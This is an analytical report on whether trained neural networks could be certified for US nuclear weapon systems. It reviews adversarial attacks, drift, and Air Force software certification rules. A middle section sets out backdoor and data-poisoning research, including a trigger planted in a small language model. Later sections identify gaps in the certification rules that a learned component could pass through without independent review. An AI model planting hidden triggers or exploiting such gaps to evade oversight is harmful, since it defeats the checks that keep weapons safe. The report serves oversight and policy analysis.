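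The researchers calibrated the method on computer-generated images and tested it on laboratory photographs. The 90 percent guarantee held for only 80.4 percent of photographs in soft light and 66.0 percent in harsh light. In some of the failures, the circles were inconsistent with each other, so the user could at least tell that something was wrong. But in 8.0 percent of all soft-light photographs and 18.1 percent of all harsh-light ones, the method returned a plausible range that did not contain the truth. When the researchers lowered the guarantee to 70 percent, these silent failures rose to 43.5 percent in soft light.

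Altering the calibration images to look like the photographs cut silent failures to at most 3.3 percent at every level reported. At the 90 percent level, this made the circles much larger and the estimates less precise. It also required unlabelled photographs taken under the conditions of use, which a missile's designers might not have.

In the star example, a model that misreads an image could still produce a full list of star names with high scores, which would lead to a false correction. The random 2s in 1980 looked wrong to the staff, but a trained model's mistakes look like its normal answers. Geometry offers some protection because correctly named stars must all fit a single camera direction, and SIGNN++ uses this to reject bad matches. A model that judges whether an attack is under way has no equivalent of the star catalogue to check its answers against.

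### Small changes to the input

Someone who wants a model to fail can search for small changes to its input that cause large changes in its output. In an image, tiny changes to many thousands of pixels can add up to have this effect. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, gave this vulnerability as one reason machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control, and noted that it had no known solution.

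These attacks still work on recent models. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports digital tests of patterned patches against a program that finds vehicles in aerial pictures. In one setting, the patches cut the detection score from 34.15 percent to between 6.38 and 13.50 percent, though the program wasn't very accurate there even without them.

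*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) tests attacks on the navigation of a ground robot and a drone, which worked out their position outdoors by comparing camera images with 500 stored ones. Disturbing the images increased the position errors, measured against satellite positioning on six routes. But the researchers inserted the disturbances inside the robot's software, and an attacker with that much access to a missile could do harm without exploiting any weakness of machine learning.

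Deliberate manipulation of the input is probably the least worrying failure mechanism for the star camera. An enemy can't move the stars and would have only minutes to interfere with the camera's view. A model that monitors the silo's fence or interprets radar returns is more exposed, because an enemy can control part of its input.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also tamper with a model before it enters service by adding misleading examples to its training data. The aim may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model passes ordinary tests because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

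*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the effect of the poison. Its simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The researchers then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the network labelled 9.8 percent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. When 5, 6, 8 and 9 had no patch, the network labelled at most 0.3 percent of them as 7, so a normal test would have found almost nothing.

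The type of clean data mattered. When the researchers instead added the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate fell to 6.2 percent. They reason that either the patch or the shape of the digit could explain the label 7 in the poisoned images, and that clean images of the same digits rule out the shape, leaving only the patch.

They express this in a formula for how strongly the model learns the hidden behaviour:

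L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to L ≈ 0.76.

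The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request in this set came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered Michael in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training set, it answered him in German 72 percent of the time.

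The language result is weak evidence about a missile component because it depends on the two models starting from the same parameters, and the researchers tested only small models and poison they had made themselves. The digit network is a better comparison, since a star model is also a classifier and could be small. But the star model's developers would calculate the labels from a catalogue, so an attacker would probably need access to their simulator, data they had bought or a pre-trained model they had built on.

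Even if an inspector trains a test model on each supplier's data separately and finds nothing wrong, the combined data may still be unsafe. Reading the examples one by one may not reveal the problem either, because each can look harmless.

### Drift and updates

The equipment around a frozen model changes over time as mountings shift, sensors age, and technicians replace cameras with newer types. Sohn and colleagues note that the original SIGNN depends heavily on how accurately the camera measures brightness. A replacement camera with a different response could therefore make a certified star model less accurate without any change to the model. ROSIA, a conventional program in the same comparison, is also sensitive to brightness.

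Engineers can correct some of this with conventional methods. *Compensating Star-Trackers Misalignments with Adaptive Multi-Model Estimation* (Ganganath, Servadio and Lee, 2026) describes a method that, in simulations, estimated how far a small spacecraft's star cameras had shifted out of alignment, to within arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). But the method is for deep-space missions, which last far longer than an ICBM's half-hour flight. None of these studies followed a learned navigation model through years of service, so there is less evidence on drift than on the other mechanisms.

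Retraining, the obvious response to drift, produces a new model. Church and Nikolian trained their system three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. The average error in harsh light ranged from 1.49 to 1.79 degrees. The difference is small, but the three versions won't necessarily fail on the same images, so test results for one don't automatically apply to another.

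Retraining could also make old poisoned data harmful, even if nobody acts maliciously during the update. Suppose a few poisoned examples have sat harmlessly in the training set for years, and the team adds thousands of clean images from a new camera. This would resemble the experiment by Clarke and colleagues if the team trained on the old and new data together and the clean images matched the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger.

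### The case for the learned component

Conventional programs also fail. In the night-sky photographs, Tetra failed on about one image in five and SIGNN++ on one in 67. The gap was wider in some harder cases. In one sequence, where the camera turned at 0.6 degrees per second and the stars left streaks, SIGNN++ solved two-thirds of the images and the two conventional programs solved one in nine. If a missile needed the star correction, a designer who rejected machine learning on principle would be choosing the component that fails more often, which would weaken the "always" half of surety.

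SIGNN++ solves more images than Tetra but does not measure direction more precisely. Its average error was 0.203 degrees and Tetra's was 0.183, which is not a significant difference. SIGNN++ also combines a learned part with a conventional check, so its success is better evidence for that combination than for learned components in general.

These results wouldn't be enough to justify replacing a conventional component in a missile. The developers designed the training data to resemble the kind of images they tested on. A convincing comparison would use images from the real sensor that neither team had seen, including images of the rare conditions that matter most, such as glare. Engineers would also put as much effort into tuning the conventional program as the learned one.

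It would also count refusals separately from silent errors. If the star program gives no answer, the missile carries on with its inertial estimate. If it gives a wrong answer, the missile may apply a false correction and end up worse off than with no camera at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional program refuses 20 percent of images and is never silently wrong, while a learned one refuses 1 percent and is silently wrong on 0.5 percent. If a silent error does k times as much harm as a refusal, the learned program is better only when

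0.01 + 0.005k < 0.20,

which means k must be below 38. The value of k depends on what the rest of the missile does with a wrong position, so tests of the star model alone cannot supply it.

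## How is nuclear weapon software certified now?

The Air Force Safety Center decides whether a US Air Force design meets the nuclear safety rules. It certifies nuclear critical software, meaning software that can affect a critical signal or block a safing command, only as a complete release. The Air Force does this because two programs can each be safe alone but unsafe together, for example when they share a processor. The center can reject a release with a known safety defect even if the developer promises to fix it in the next version.

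### From the surety standards to the certified list

Certification starts from the four surety standards, which concern accidents, deliberate unauthorised acts, inadvertent acts and unauthorised access. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, they had not changed in substance from 1960 until the revision of December 2024. The standards are too general to test a program against, so much of certification consists of turning them into testable requirements.

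The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, sets out the procedure. When the programme office, the team that buys and maintains a weapon system, wants to add or change something, it writes an impact statement describing the item and its likely effect on certification. If the item is on the path of a critical signal, or connects to something on that path, the statement must include a critical signal analysis. This analysis traces each signal from human intent to its effect and explains what each component on the way could do to the signal and what protects the signal.

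The Safety Center, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center and the command that will use the item then decide whether it needs certification. If they find no impact, the process normally ends. The office that wants the change writes the impact statement, and a mistake in it could let the software skip every later check.

If the item needs certification, the Nuclear Weapons Center lists the tasks, and the programme office turns them into a plan with dates and responsibilities. The Safety Center decides how strictly to check the software. For the stricter checks, the programme office appoints a verification organisation separate from the developer, and the Safety Center must agree that it is independent.

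The verification organisation derives broad safety objectives from the Air Force's requirements, then detailed safety requirements, then the procedures and tools for testing them. For example, an objective might be that nobody can launch the missile by accident. A requirement under it might be that the software sends the launch signal only after two distinct human actions, and a procedure would try to trigger the signal with only one action. The organisation has to show that its objectives cover every requirement and that each test traces back to a requirement. It puts all this in a verification plan, which the Safety Center must approve before the tests begin.

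After testing, the verification organisation sends its report directly to the Safety Center. The report gives the result of each procedure and names the person who carried it out. It must also explain how the testers used data that represents real operations and ran the software on production-equivalent hardware or on a simulation they can show to be equivalent.

The testers write a discrepancy report for every error in the release. The Safety Center or its delegate judges whether the error affects safety, and the developer has to deal with the errors that do. Ordinary reports go to the programme office, but the testers must send any report of suspected sabotage straight to the Safety Center.

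The programme office then gathers the evidence into a surety evaluation. Software can pass with known departures from the rules, but the office must assess how likely each departure is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. It must also decide what to do about the risk and have a designated authority formally accept it.

If the Safety Center is satisfied, it issues a safety certification letter. Design certification can also require evidence that the item is compatible with the weapon, approved safety rules for operating the whole system, and approved instructions for crews and technicians. The Nuclear Weapons Center then enters the item in the Master Nuclear Certification List with the status "Design". Crews can't use it in nuclear operations until its status changes to "Nuclear". That happens only when the first unit has qualified its people and met the other operational requirements,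 which usually include an inspection. Any later change that could affect the certification restarts the process at the impact statement.

### The three software checks

The Safety Center can require three kinds of checks. The strictest is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), which is independent and includes a search for sabotage. The Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) is also independent but does not include that search. The third, nuclear safety regression testing, is a retest of certified software after an update that the Safety Center thinks is unlikely to affect nuclear functions.

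| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers look for | Required functions, unintended actions and sabotage | Required functions | Harm to critical signals from an update |
| Typical trigger | Software starts, alters or validates a critical signal | Software supplies navigation data, carries targeting data or tests critical components | Update to software that connects to nuclear critical software |
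| Who does it | Verification organisation | Verification organisation | Usually the developer |
| Source of the tests | Verification organisation writes its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions | Verification organisation may reuse the developer's | Developer's own tests |

Testers can complete an NSATE by working through a list of required functions. For an NSCCA, they must also show that the software does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety, and no list covers everything a program might do. The Department of the Air Force generally accepts inspection and analysis as evidence that software complies, but warns that running the software is more likely to expose abnormal behaviour, particularly in complex systems.

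Even harmless software needs an NSCCA if it shares unpartitioned memory with software that affects a critical signal, because a fault in one could corrupt the other. The required evaluation also depends on how much humans are involved. A camera program that tells deer from intruders would probably need an NSATE if guards act on its alerts, and an NSCCA if the system's security depended on it alone. It would need neither if the National Security Agency (NSA), or another agency that the Safety Center accepts, had already approved the security system.

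Under the current rules, the hypothetical star camera's model could enter the missile without an independent software check. A component that supplies navigation information normally needs an NSATE, but the Air Force drops this requirement when the weapon system combines at least two independent navigation sources that rely on different phenomena, such as inertial navigation and radar. Inertial navigation and star sightings appear to qualify, though the programme office would have to record its reasons for skipping the NSATE.

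The software that combines the two sources would most likely need an NSCCA. Its testers would examine how it handles the model's answers, but might not examine how the model produces them. They could ask for access to the model if they saw a possible safety impact. The Safety Center could also bring the model into the analysis by deciding that the model itself affects navigation validation, which is a critical signal. The text can be read either way, and a programme under schedule pressure would have reason to prefer the reading that requires less analysis.

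Regression testing covers changes such as rebuilding nuclear critical software without altering its source code. The developer reruns the tests showing that critical signals operate only when authorised and that safing commands always work. The Safety Center can still demand an NSATE or NSCCA if many small updates accumulate. It also forbids continuous delivery, the practice of sending frequent updates straight to users, for any software that needs either check. Other software on the same weapon system may receive such updates, but only if none of its data flows into the nuclear critical software. A model retrained every few weeks therefore could not send data to the missile's navigation computer if that computer runs nuclear critical software.

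### How the Air Force keeps testers independent

The verification organisation must be separate from the developer in management, funding and technical work. The two can't belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.

The developer may not bring a former verifier onto the same programme for three years, or for the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer. The verifier can still take a job elsewhere in the company. Everyone in the verification organisation signs an agreement not to disclose its requirements or methods.

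The testers must not share their methods or plans with the developer, and even discrepancy reports should leave out details that would reveal which test found the error. A developer who knew the tests could write software that passes them without being safe, and a saboteur could hide a fault where the tests would miss it. Machine learning engineers hold back test data for a similar reason.

Testers also get their own copies of the tools that turn source code into a running program. The developer supplies only what testers need to reproduce its working environment, and they get the rest from the original suppliers. They rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the delivered file, bit for bit. This comparison can reveal a change that someone made after the testers read the source, or one that a compromised tool inserted on the developer's side. A mistake in the source would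 not show up, because both copies would contain it.

For a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the verification organisation must write its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions before it sees the developer's tests. It must also protect its work from sabotage and record who changed each file. The developer and the verification organisation may share a laboratory if the verification organisation justifies it and the government approves the oversight, but they cannot use it at the same time.

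### The dispute over the F-35A

These rules are hard to follow when the developer owns the only suitable laboratory. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) examined three aircraft, the F-15E, B-2 and F-35A, whose designs the Air Force certified in 2022 for carrying the B61-12 nuclear bomb. The software manual that applies to missiles also applies to these aircraft.

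The Inspector General found that the Air Force had completed the required tasks for all three. But in October 2021 the Safety Center complained of a "violation of independence" in the F-35A's independent verification. The reasons appear in the verification team's report from that June. Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, had been reluctant to give full access to its source code and laboratories. It did provide the code for the aircraft's nuclear role and helped the team find the relevant parts. The team tested the software in Lockheed Martin's laboratory, where the company's engineers configured and operated the equipment.

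The Safety Center and the F-35 programme office agreed in December 2021 on how to resolve the concerns, and the Safety Center issued the safety certification letter in July 2022. The Department of Defense Inspector General later concluded that the verifiers had remained independent. In March 2024 the head of the Air Force's weapons safety division wrote that the certification was valid, but that the verifiers had not stayed independent throughout and the Safety Center had needed to intervene. The Inspector General replied that the Safety Center had not documented a breach of any regulation.

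The verification team's account supports the Safety Center's position, because testers who depend on the developer to find the code and operate the laboratory are not technically independent in any ordinary sense. The Inspector General relied partly on interviews and on the team's signed statement that it had been independent, and did not evaluate the technical accuracy of the certifications. But the Inspector General was right that the rules made a breach hard to prove, because they required technical, managerial and financial independence without defining these terms.

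The report recommended that the Air Force define these terms, explain how to choose a verification team, and state when the team may use a contractor's laboratory, equipment and software. The 2022 amendment to the manual already gives more detail on separating the organisations and sharing laboratories, but it lacks full definitions. The same problem could easily arise with a machine learning component, because the developer may own the training data and the only realistic simulator.

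### Which rules are in force?

The Air Force has been rewriting the software manual since March 2023. It told the Inspector General that it planned to hold a conference in May 2024 and publish the manual in April 2025. In June 2025, experts were still working on the text at the Safety Center. Publication was expected later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 people attended the three-day meeting. The aims included keeping up with emerging technology, but Segura does not mention AI.

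The latest public edition of the manual dates from 2020 and includes changes made in August 2022. It was still on the Air Force's official publications site on 13 July 2026. Its chapters on verification and certification don't mention AI or machine learning. The manual may not contain every current requirement, because the Air Force's chief of safety told the Inspector General about a June 2023 guidance memorandum that clarified the rules on independent verification.

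The Pentagon has moved faster to set rules for code that developers write with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats such code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. MeriTalk does not specify whether the guidance covers nuclear weapon software. The requirements it describes apply to AI as a development tool, so they would not settle how to certify a trained model inside a missile.

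### What the Air Force manual leaves to others

Even within an Air Force missile, the manual doesn't cover all the software. The NSA certifies the software, such as keys, codes and algorithms, that it produces for its own equipment. The Energy Department certifies the software in the equipment it supplies, including the warhead. The Department of the Air Force doesn't recertify either agency's software if the environments in which it was developed and runs are the same as when the agency approved it. A different processor, clock speed, operating system or compiler would end this exemption.

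A learned component in the warhead would therefore normally go through the Department of Energy, which has its own controls to prevent unintended or unauthorised detonation and the "subversion of weapon functionality". Its staff also take part in the Defense Department's safety reviews of complete weapon systems. If the two departments' staffs cannot settle a dispute, it can go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of senior officials, under procedures from the Department of Energy (2009).

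The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that disagreements with the Air Force had affected the NNSA's oversight of tests on the electronics that connect aircraft to nuclear bombs. If a missile's warhead and guidance computer both contained trained models, the Departments of Energy and Defense would need to agree on what happens when one model's output reaches the other.

The Air Force manual doesn't cover the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The Department of Defense (2014) requires the services to evaluate nuclear weapon systems against the surety standards throughout each system's life, so the Navy must meet the same general standards. But the three checks and the three-year hiring bar are the Air Force's own way of meeting those standards and don't bind the Navy.

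The Air Force's rules apply to some foreign forces. The service may not let another country use American nuclear weapons until it has confirmation that the country's systems, equipment and procedures meet the same certification criteria, according to the Department of the Air Force. NATO countries that host the weapons receive an extract from the certified list because they cannot access the full version. The rules do not cover other countries' own nuclear weapons.

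Britain's Ministry of Defence has a Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator that oversees its nuclear weapons programme. But Britain draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, so American checks probably matter more for the software inside the missile. France has a government delegate for nuclear safety in defence. In Russia, the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate looks after nuclear warheads, and military representatives at arms factories accept equipment for the ministry. China also posts military representatives to arms manufacturers. Representatives who accept finished equipment do part of the work of an American verification organisation, but their presence alone doesn't show whether they read source code or keep the tests secret from the developer.

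## Could a neural network pass the existing certification rules?

A small frozen neural network could probably satisfy most of the binding rules in the US Air Force's software manual. A neural network passes its input through layers of multiplications and additions, and the program that does this arithmetic is short and easy to read. But everything the network has learned is in its parameters, and few of the rules would require anyone to find out what those parameters do.

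The Department of the Air Force manual uses "shall" for requirements, each with a code showing who may waive it, and "should" for guidance, which has no such code. The Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply to an item, so the verdicts below are an unofficial interpretation of the text. They assume that the hypothetical star model is frozen, that its developers have rewritten it in C, and that it must undergo an independent software check.

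| Clause | Force | Rule | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Definition | Data files and parameters that affect the weapon's operation are software | Parameters need certification |
| 4.4.3.1 | Should | Source code, even auto-generated, is intelligible and easy to audit | Program passes, parameters probably fail |
| 4.5.1, 4.6.2 | Should | Testers rebuild the software and compare it bit for bit | Passes without anyone repeating the training |
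| 8.2.1 | Shall | Safety requirements trace to the lowest unit of software | Disputed |
| 8.2.7 | Shall | Developers break the software down by function | Disputed |
| 8.2.9 | Shall | Developers fully review the source code of outside software | Probably fails if built on another organisation's model |
| 8.3.3 | Shall | Only certified configurations enter service | Passes |
| 8.4 | Shall | Software cannot modify its own instructions | Passes |
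| 8.15.1 | Shall | No unused code | Passes easily |
| 8.16.2 | Shall, for software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands | No random or otherwise unpredictable order of execution | Passes on a suitable processor |
| 9.2.2 | Shall | A mature standard language, specifically Ada, C or C++ | Passes |
| 9.2.5 | Shall | The same memory layout in every run | Passes |

### What counts as the source code?

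Suppose the developers deliver one file with a C program of a few hundred lines that does the network's arithmetic, and another with a million parameters. The Department of the Air Force would count both as software, but the manual has no category for parameters produced by training. They could be classed as data, source code or the output of a tool, and the network's chances of passing depend on which class applies.

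Treating the network's parameters as data suits the developers best. The program then looks up constants, much as a conventional star tracker looks up positions in a catalogue. But a reviewer has nothing to check a single parameter against, whereas a catalogue entry can be checked against the sky.

The clearest objection to a neural network in the manual is that auto-generated source code should be "intelligible and easily audited", though this is only guidance. If trained parameters count as such code, a network with a million of them would not meet that standard. The Air Force was probably thinking of tools that turn an engineer's diagram into code, where a reviewer can compare the two. Testers may consult models and design documents, but not as the sole basis of their evaluation, so a good description of the training would not be enough.

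The parameters could also be the output of a tool, which would make the training data and the training program the real source. The manual's requirements generally apply to the product of "any technology involving automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". Calling thousands of labelled star images a design language is a stretch, but this interpretation fits a network best because the images determine what it does. Testers would then have to examine the training data as carefully as they examine code.

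The evaluators may be able to demand the training data in any case. The programme office must give them everything they need to verify that the software complies, and they could reasonably argue that this includes that data.

### The rules that would cause trouble

Traceability is the most serious binding obstacle. The Department of the Air Force requires developers to trace safety requirements down to the lowest unit of software, "typically the function or procedure". For example, the star model might be required to give no answer when glare hides the stars. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the function that measures brightness and rejects the image. The functions in a network's program multiply and add, and all of them contribute to every answer, so a reviewer cannot trace the glare requirement to a particular function.

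Tracing is meant to reach pieces small enough to check, and a network with a million parameters is too large to count as one. The developers could still argue that the whole network is one function, since it takes an image and returns star names, so the trace can stop there. The word "typically" allows this reading, and they could answer the rule about breaking software down by function in the same way.

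The Safety Center could also rely on a general hardware requirement. The Department of the Air Force (2023) requires every weapon system to be "designed to enable verification of all applicable design criteria". If testers can't tell whether a network meets a criterion, the Center could refuse it for that reason alone.

Many developers start from a published network that another organisation has trained, and they often have no access to the training data. The manual forbids open-source and commercial software unless its source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. A developer could review the published program but not training data that its owner had not released, so a star model would be easier to certify if its developers trained it from scratch.

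### The rules a network passes too easily

The ban on unused code is meant to keep out instructions that nobody has tested. The Department of the Air Force prefers to check this with statement coverage, which means running tests until every line of the program has executed. A typical unit in a network computes

y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where the x values are its inputs and b and the w values are parameters. The program repeats this line for every unit, so a single photograph can be enough to execute nearly all of it.

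In a conventional program, the line that handles glare runs only when an image contains glare, so testers must find such an image to cover that line. A network has no separate line for glare, so coverage testing doesn't require one of these images. Coverage testing wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger either. In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the network used the same arithmetic whether or not the white patch was there.

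The rule against unpredictable execution covers only software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands, and the star model does neither. Even if the rule applied, a frozen network wouldn't need an exemption, because the randomness is in the training. The main risk comes from processors that divide work among many cores while running. They may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the rule forbids allocating cores this way. All the software must still follow coding standards that require deterministic execution, so a single processor with a fixed schedule would be safer.

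The rules on languages and memory are mostly an inconvenience. Developers usually train networks in Python, and some of their tools compile code while it is running, which the Air Force does not accept. But they can convert the trained network to C, and a network of fixed size can use the same memory every time it runs.

Rebuilding the software also proves less for a neural network than for ordinary software. Testers would copy the parameters into the rebuilt program, so a match wouldn't show that the parameters came from the training data the developers described. To check that, the testers would have to repeat the training with the same data in the same order, the same random starting point, the same software and probably the same kind of processor. This is realistic for a small star model if the developers plan for it from the start, but probably not for a large model that somebody else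 trained years ago.

### A model that keeps learning

Read literally, the ban on self-modifying code does not rule out a model that learns in service. The Department of the Air Force forbids software that can change its own instructions or those of another application, but learning changes a network's weights while the instructions to multiply and add stay the same. The memory rules similarly keep object code read-only but let variables change.

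The manual's wording supports a reasonable argument for the other side. Its definition of software covers machine instructions "or code interpreted by such instructions", and lists parameters and data files alongside scripts. A script that rewrote itself would surely break the ban, even though the processor reads a script as data. Parameters control what a program does in much the same way.

Whichever side is right, other rules would probably stop a model that kept learning in operation. The Air Force may field only certified configurations, and testers should show that the certified and operational versions are identical, but these would differ as soon as the model learned something. The software must also verify its files before it starts running, and a changed parameter file would not match the certified copy. Guidance on the fixed memory layout excludes "run-time dependent configurations".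 A model that updated itself would also bypass the independent testers, as would continuous delivery, which the Air Force forbids.

Ordinary navigation software also changes its data as it runs. For example, it may estimate how far a gyroscope has drifted and use the estimate in the next calculation. A missile could not navigate if every new number created a new configuration. Engineers choose the few quantities that may change, know what each one means and can set limits on it. Learning, however, can change all the parameters at once, and nobody knows in advance which combinations are safe.

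The manual's rule on wear-levelling, a technique that moves data around a memory chip so that no part wears out early, is a useful precedent. For memory that can affect critical signals, the Air Force allows wear-levelling only if developers test every possible combination of addresses. A similar rule for learning would let a program change its own data only if testers had verified the program for every value the data could take. The gyroscope estimate might pass, but a million adjustable parameters could not, because they have too many possible combinations of values to test.

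The star model would gain little from learning during use, because it works for a few minutes at most. An intruder detector would gain more by adapting to the snow and wildlife around its silo, but its developers could instead collect images there, retrain the model elsewhere and submit the result as a new release.

### The star model and the software that uses it

The star model might avoid most of the rules in the table. The Department of the Air Force applies its coding rules to software that undergoes an NSATE or NSCCA, and missiles with two independent navigation sources are exempt from the NSATE.

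Star sightings probably don't deserve this exemption. A star camera measures which way it is pointing, so it needs the inertial system's estimate to work out a position, although the inertial system can work without the camera. If the model also uses that estimate to decide which stars to expect, an inertial error could make it misidentify them, and the two sources might then agree because of that error. At the least, the programme office should have to show that the model identifies stars from the image alone.

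The rules also treat old and new missiles differently. Testers who perform an NSCCA, the strictest check, on a modified version of certified software must analyse every component that connects to it, but testers examining new software don't have to. Suppose the Air Force added the same star model to both of its missiles. Testers would probably have to analyse the model in Minuteman III, because adding it would mean modifying certified navigation software, but they wouldn't have to in Sentinel, where the software is new. There is no obvious safety reason to scrutinise the newer missile less.

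The software that fuses the star correction with the inertial data is conventional code, so it should meet the rules in the table with little difficulty, even in an NSCCA. The problem is its input. The Air Force requires software to check messages from uncertified equipment bit by bit and to confirm that each value is valid. These checks catch corrupted messages, but they can miss a correction based on the wrong star, because its value can still be valid.

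Navigation validation is a later safeguard. The Department of the Air Force requires a guided missile that can't validate its navigation to prevent a nuclear yield. The chance that faults and failures cause a false validation must be below one in 1,000 per missile. Let e be the chance that the star model gives a wrong answer that looks right, and m the chance that the validation accepts the resulting position. Then the model's contribution must satisfy

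e × m < 0.001.

If e were 0.5 percent, a figure invented for illustration, m would have to be below 0.2, so the validation would have to catch more than four out of five such errors. In practice it would have to catch even more, because every other fault in the system counts towards the same limit.

A developer might argue that the limit doesn't apply, because a network that names the wrong star has not suffered a fault or failure. Its processor works, and the program computes what its parameters specify. The same argument could weaken a rule in the software manual that blocks arming when a "software failure" has compromised the weapon's location. The Safety Center could settle this by ruling that a wrong answer is a failure, whatever caused it.

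### An intruder detector at a silo

How strictly testers check a camera program depends on whether guards act on its alerts. This distinction works for false alarms, because a guard can look at the picture and see that a deer caused the alert, but it works badly for missed intruders. If the program raises no alarm, nobody is watching the video, and no other sensor reacts, the guard has nothing to act on. The Safety Center would learn more by asking who would notice a missed intruder than by asking whether a guard is on duty.

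Commercial products can avoid both the NSATE and the NSCCA in some buildings. The Department of the Air Force exempts certain software in "essential facility systems", which include power, hoists and physical security in buildings where crews store or maintain nuclear weapons. Any one of these conditions is enough:

- The software is built into a commercial device, is the same in every identical device, and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's permission.
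- It has been on sale for at least five years under a commercial or common open-source licence.
- The Safety Center finds that its failure could not harm nuclear safety, and the system has other protection against that failure.

For the first two, the Air Force must also use the product as its makers intended. Earlier versions can count towards the five years, so a security camera that went on sale in 2020 could qualify even after its manufacturer replaced a simple motion detector with a neural network. The programme office should analyse whether the software is suitable, but it does not have to arrange an independent check.

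This exemption probably doesn't cover silos. In its certification instruction, the Department of the Air Force excludes ICBM launch facilities and launch control centres from essential facility systems and certifies them as part of the missile system. The hardware manual is less clear because it applies the facility rules to infrastructure "with facility-like characteristics" where weapons are on alert, which could describe a silo. The instruction is more specific, so it should prevail. The same camera might then need an NSCCA at a silo but no independent software check at a warhead storage building on the same base.

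### Test equipment and maintenance records

A fault classifier in test equipment would label the signals from a missile component as healthy or faulty. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the classifier would need certification if it checked circuits with critical functions. It would normally need an NSATE too.

A classifier in test equipment might not need certification, depending on where it is used. The Department of the Air Force does not require certification for test equipment at depots and intermediate workshops if the operating unit checks the critical circuits again before using them with a nuclear weapon. The exemption is sensible as long as the second test uses conventional methods. If the unit used the same classifier, the second test could repeat the first one's mistake.

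Retraining might also escape a new check. The Department of the Air Force does not call for an NSATE when an update to test software changes only the constants that set a test's limits, such as the highest acceptable voltage. A classifier's parameters are also constants, and they set the boundary between healthy and faulty, so a developer could present retraining as a change of limits. The wording doesn't clearly rule out this interpretation, though it is strained, because the effect of a million new parameters is much harder to see than the effect of a new voltage limit.

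Test equipment must also test itself and confirm that it can properly verify critical systems. A classifier could test itself by replaying recorded signals from good and bad parts. This would reveal a damaged parameter file, but not whether the classifier could recognise a fault missing from the recordings.

The maintenance-records agent that the Air Force wants for Minuteman III is the easiest case. It would not connect to a weapon or handle critical signals, so it probably would not need nuclear safety certification, although the Safety Center decides unclear cases. Technicians must still follow nuclear surety procedures exactly as written, and any substantive change to those steps must go through the Safety Center.

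The agent could nevertheless influence what technicians do to a missile. The Department of the Air Force requires them to troubleshoot with certified equipment and published instructions, but replacing the part "most likely to fail" does not count as troubleshooting if they follow approved technical data. An uncertified agent could therefore choose which part they replace. Replacing a good part with another good one does little harm, but the agent could also draw attention away from a part that is failing, which is the greater danger. The agent would need a new assessment if someone later connected it to test equipment so that it could choose the tests or set their limits.

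### Software from the Energy Department

A learned component in the warhead would be exempt from the Air Force's check only while its environment matched the one the Energy Department had approved. The Air Force's definition of environment includes the computer, its tools, and the physical conditions the weapon may meet between storage and its target.

This leaves out a trained model's inputs. A new sensor that records the same event slightly differently could make the model less accurate without changing the processor or the compiler. The Department of the Air Force does require programme managers to evaluate whether equipment certified by the Energy Department will operate in the environment it was designed for. Managers could treat the model's input as part of that environment, but the text does not explicitly require it.

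The exemption ends if the software performs nuclear functions on hardware that the Air Force maintains and qualifies. A model that moved from the warhead to the missile's guidance computer would need Air Force certification.

### Approved deviations

An office that cannot meet a rule can ask for a deviation. The Department of the Air Force recognises these kinds:

- **Technical:** the design departs from a rule but is essentially as safe. Approval can last indefinitely.
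- **Temporary:** the office has up to 12 months and must add other protective measures.
- **Permanent:** the departure creates a vulnerability that would be impossible or too expensive to fix. The office needs approval only once but must add protective measures, and the responsible command reviews the deviation every year.

When the problem is in the design, the programme manager first asks whether the command that will use the system supports the request. The Safety Center then tells the manager to comply, obtain a deviation or start changing the system or the rules. If a commander approves a deviation without the Safety Center's support, the design can lose its certification.

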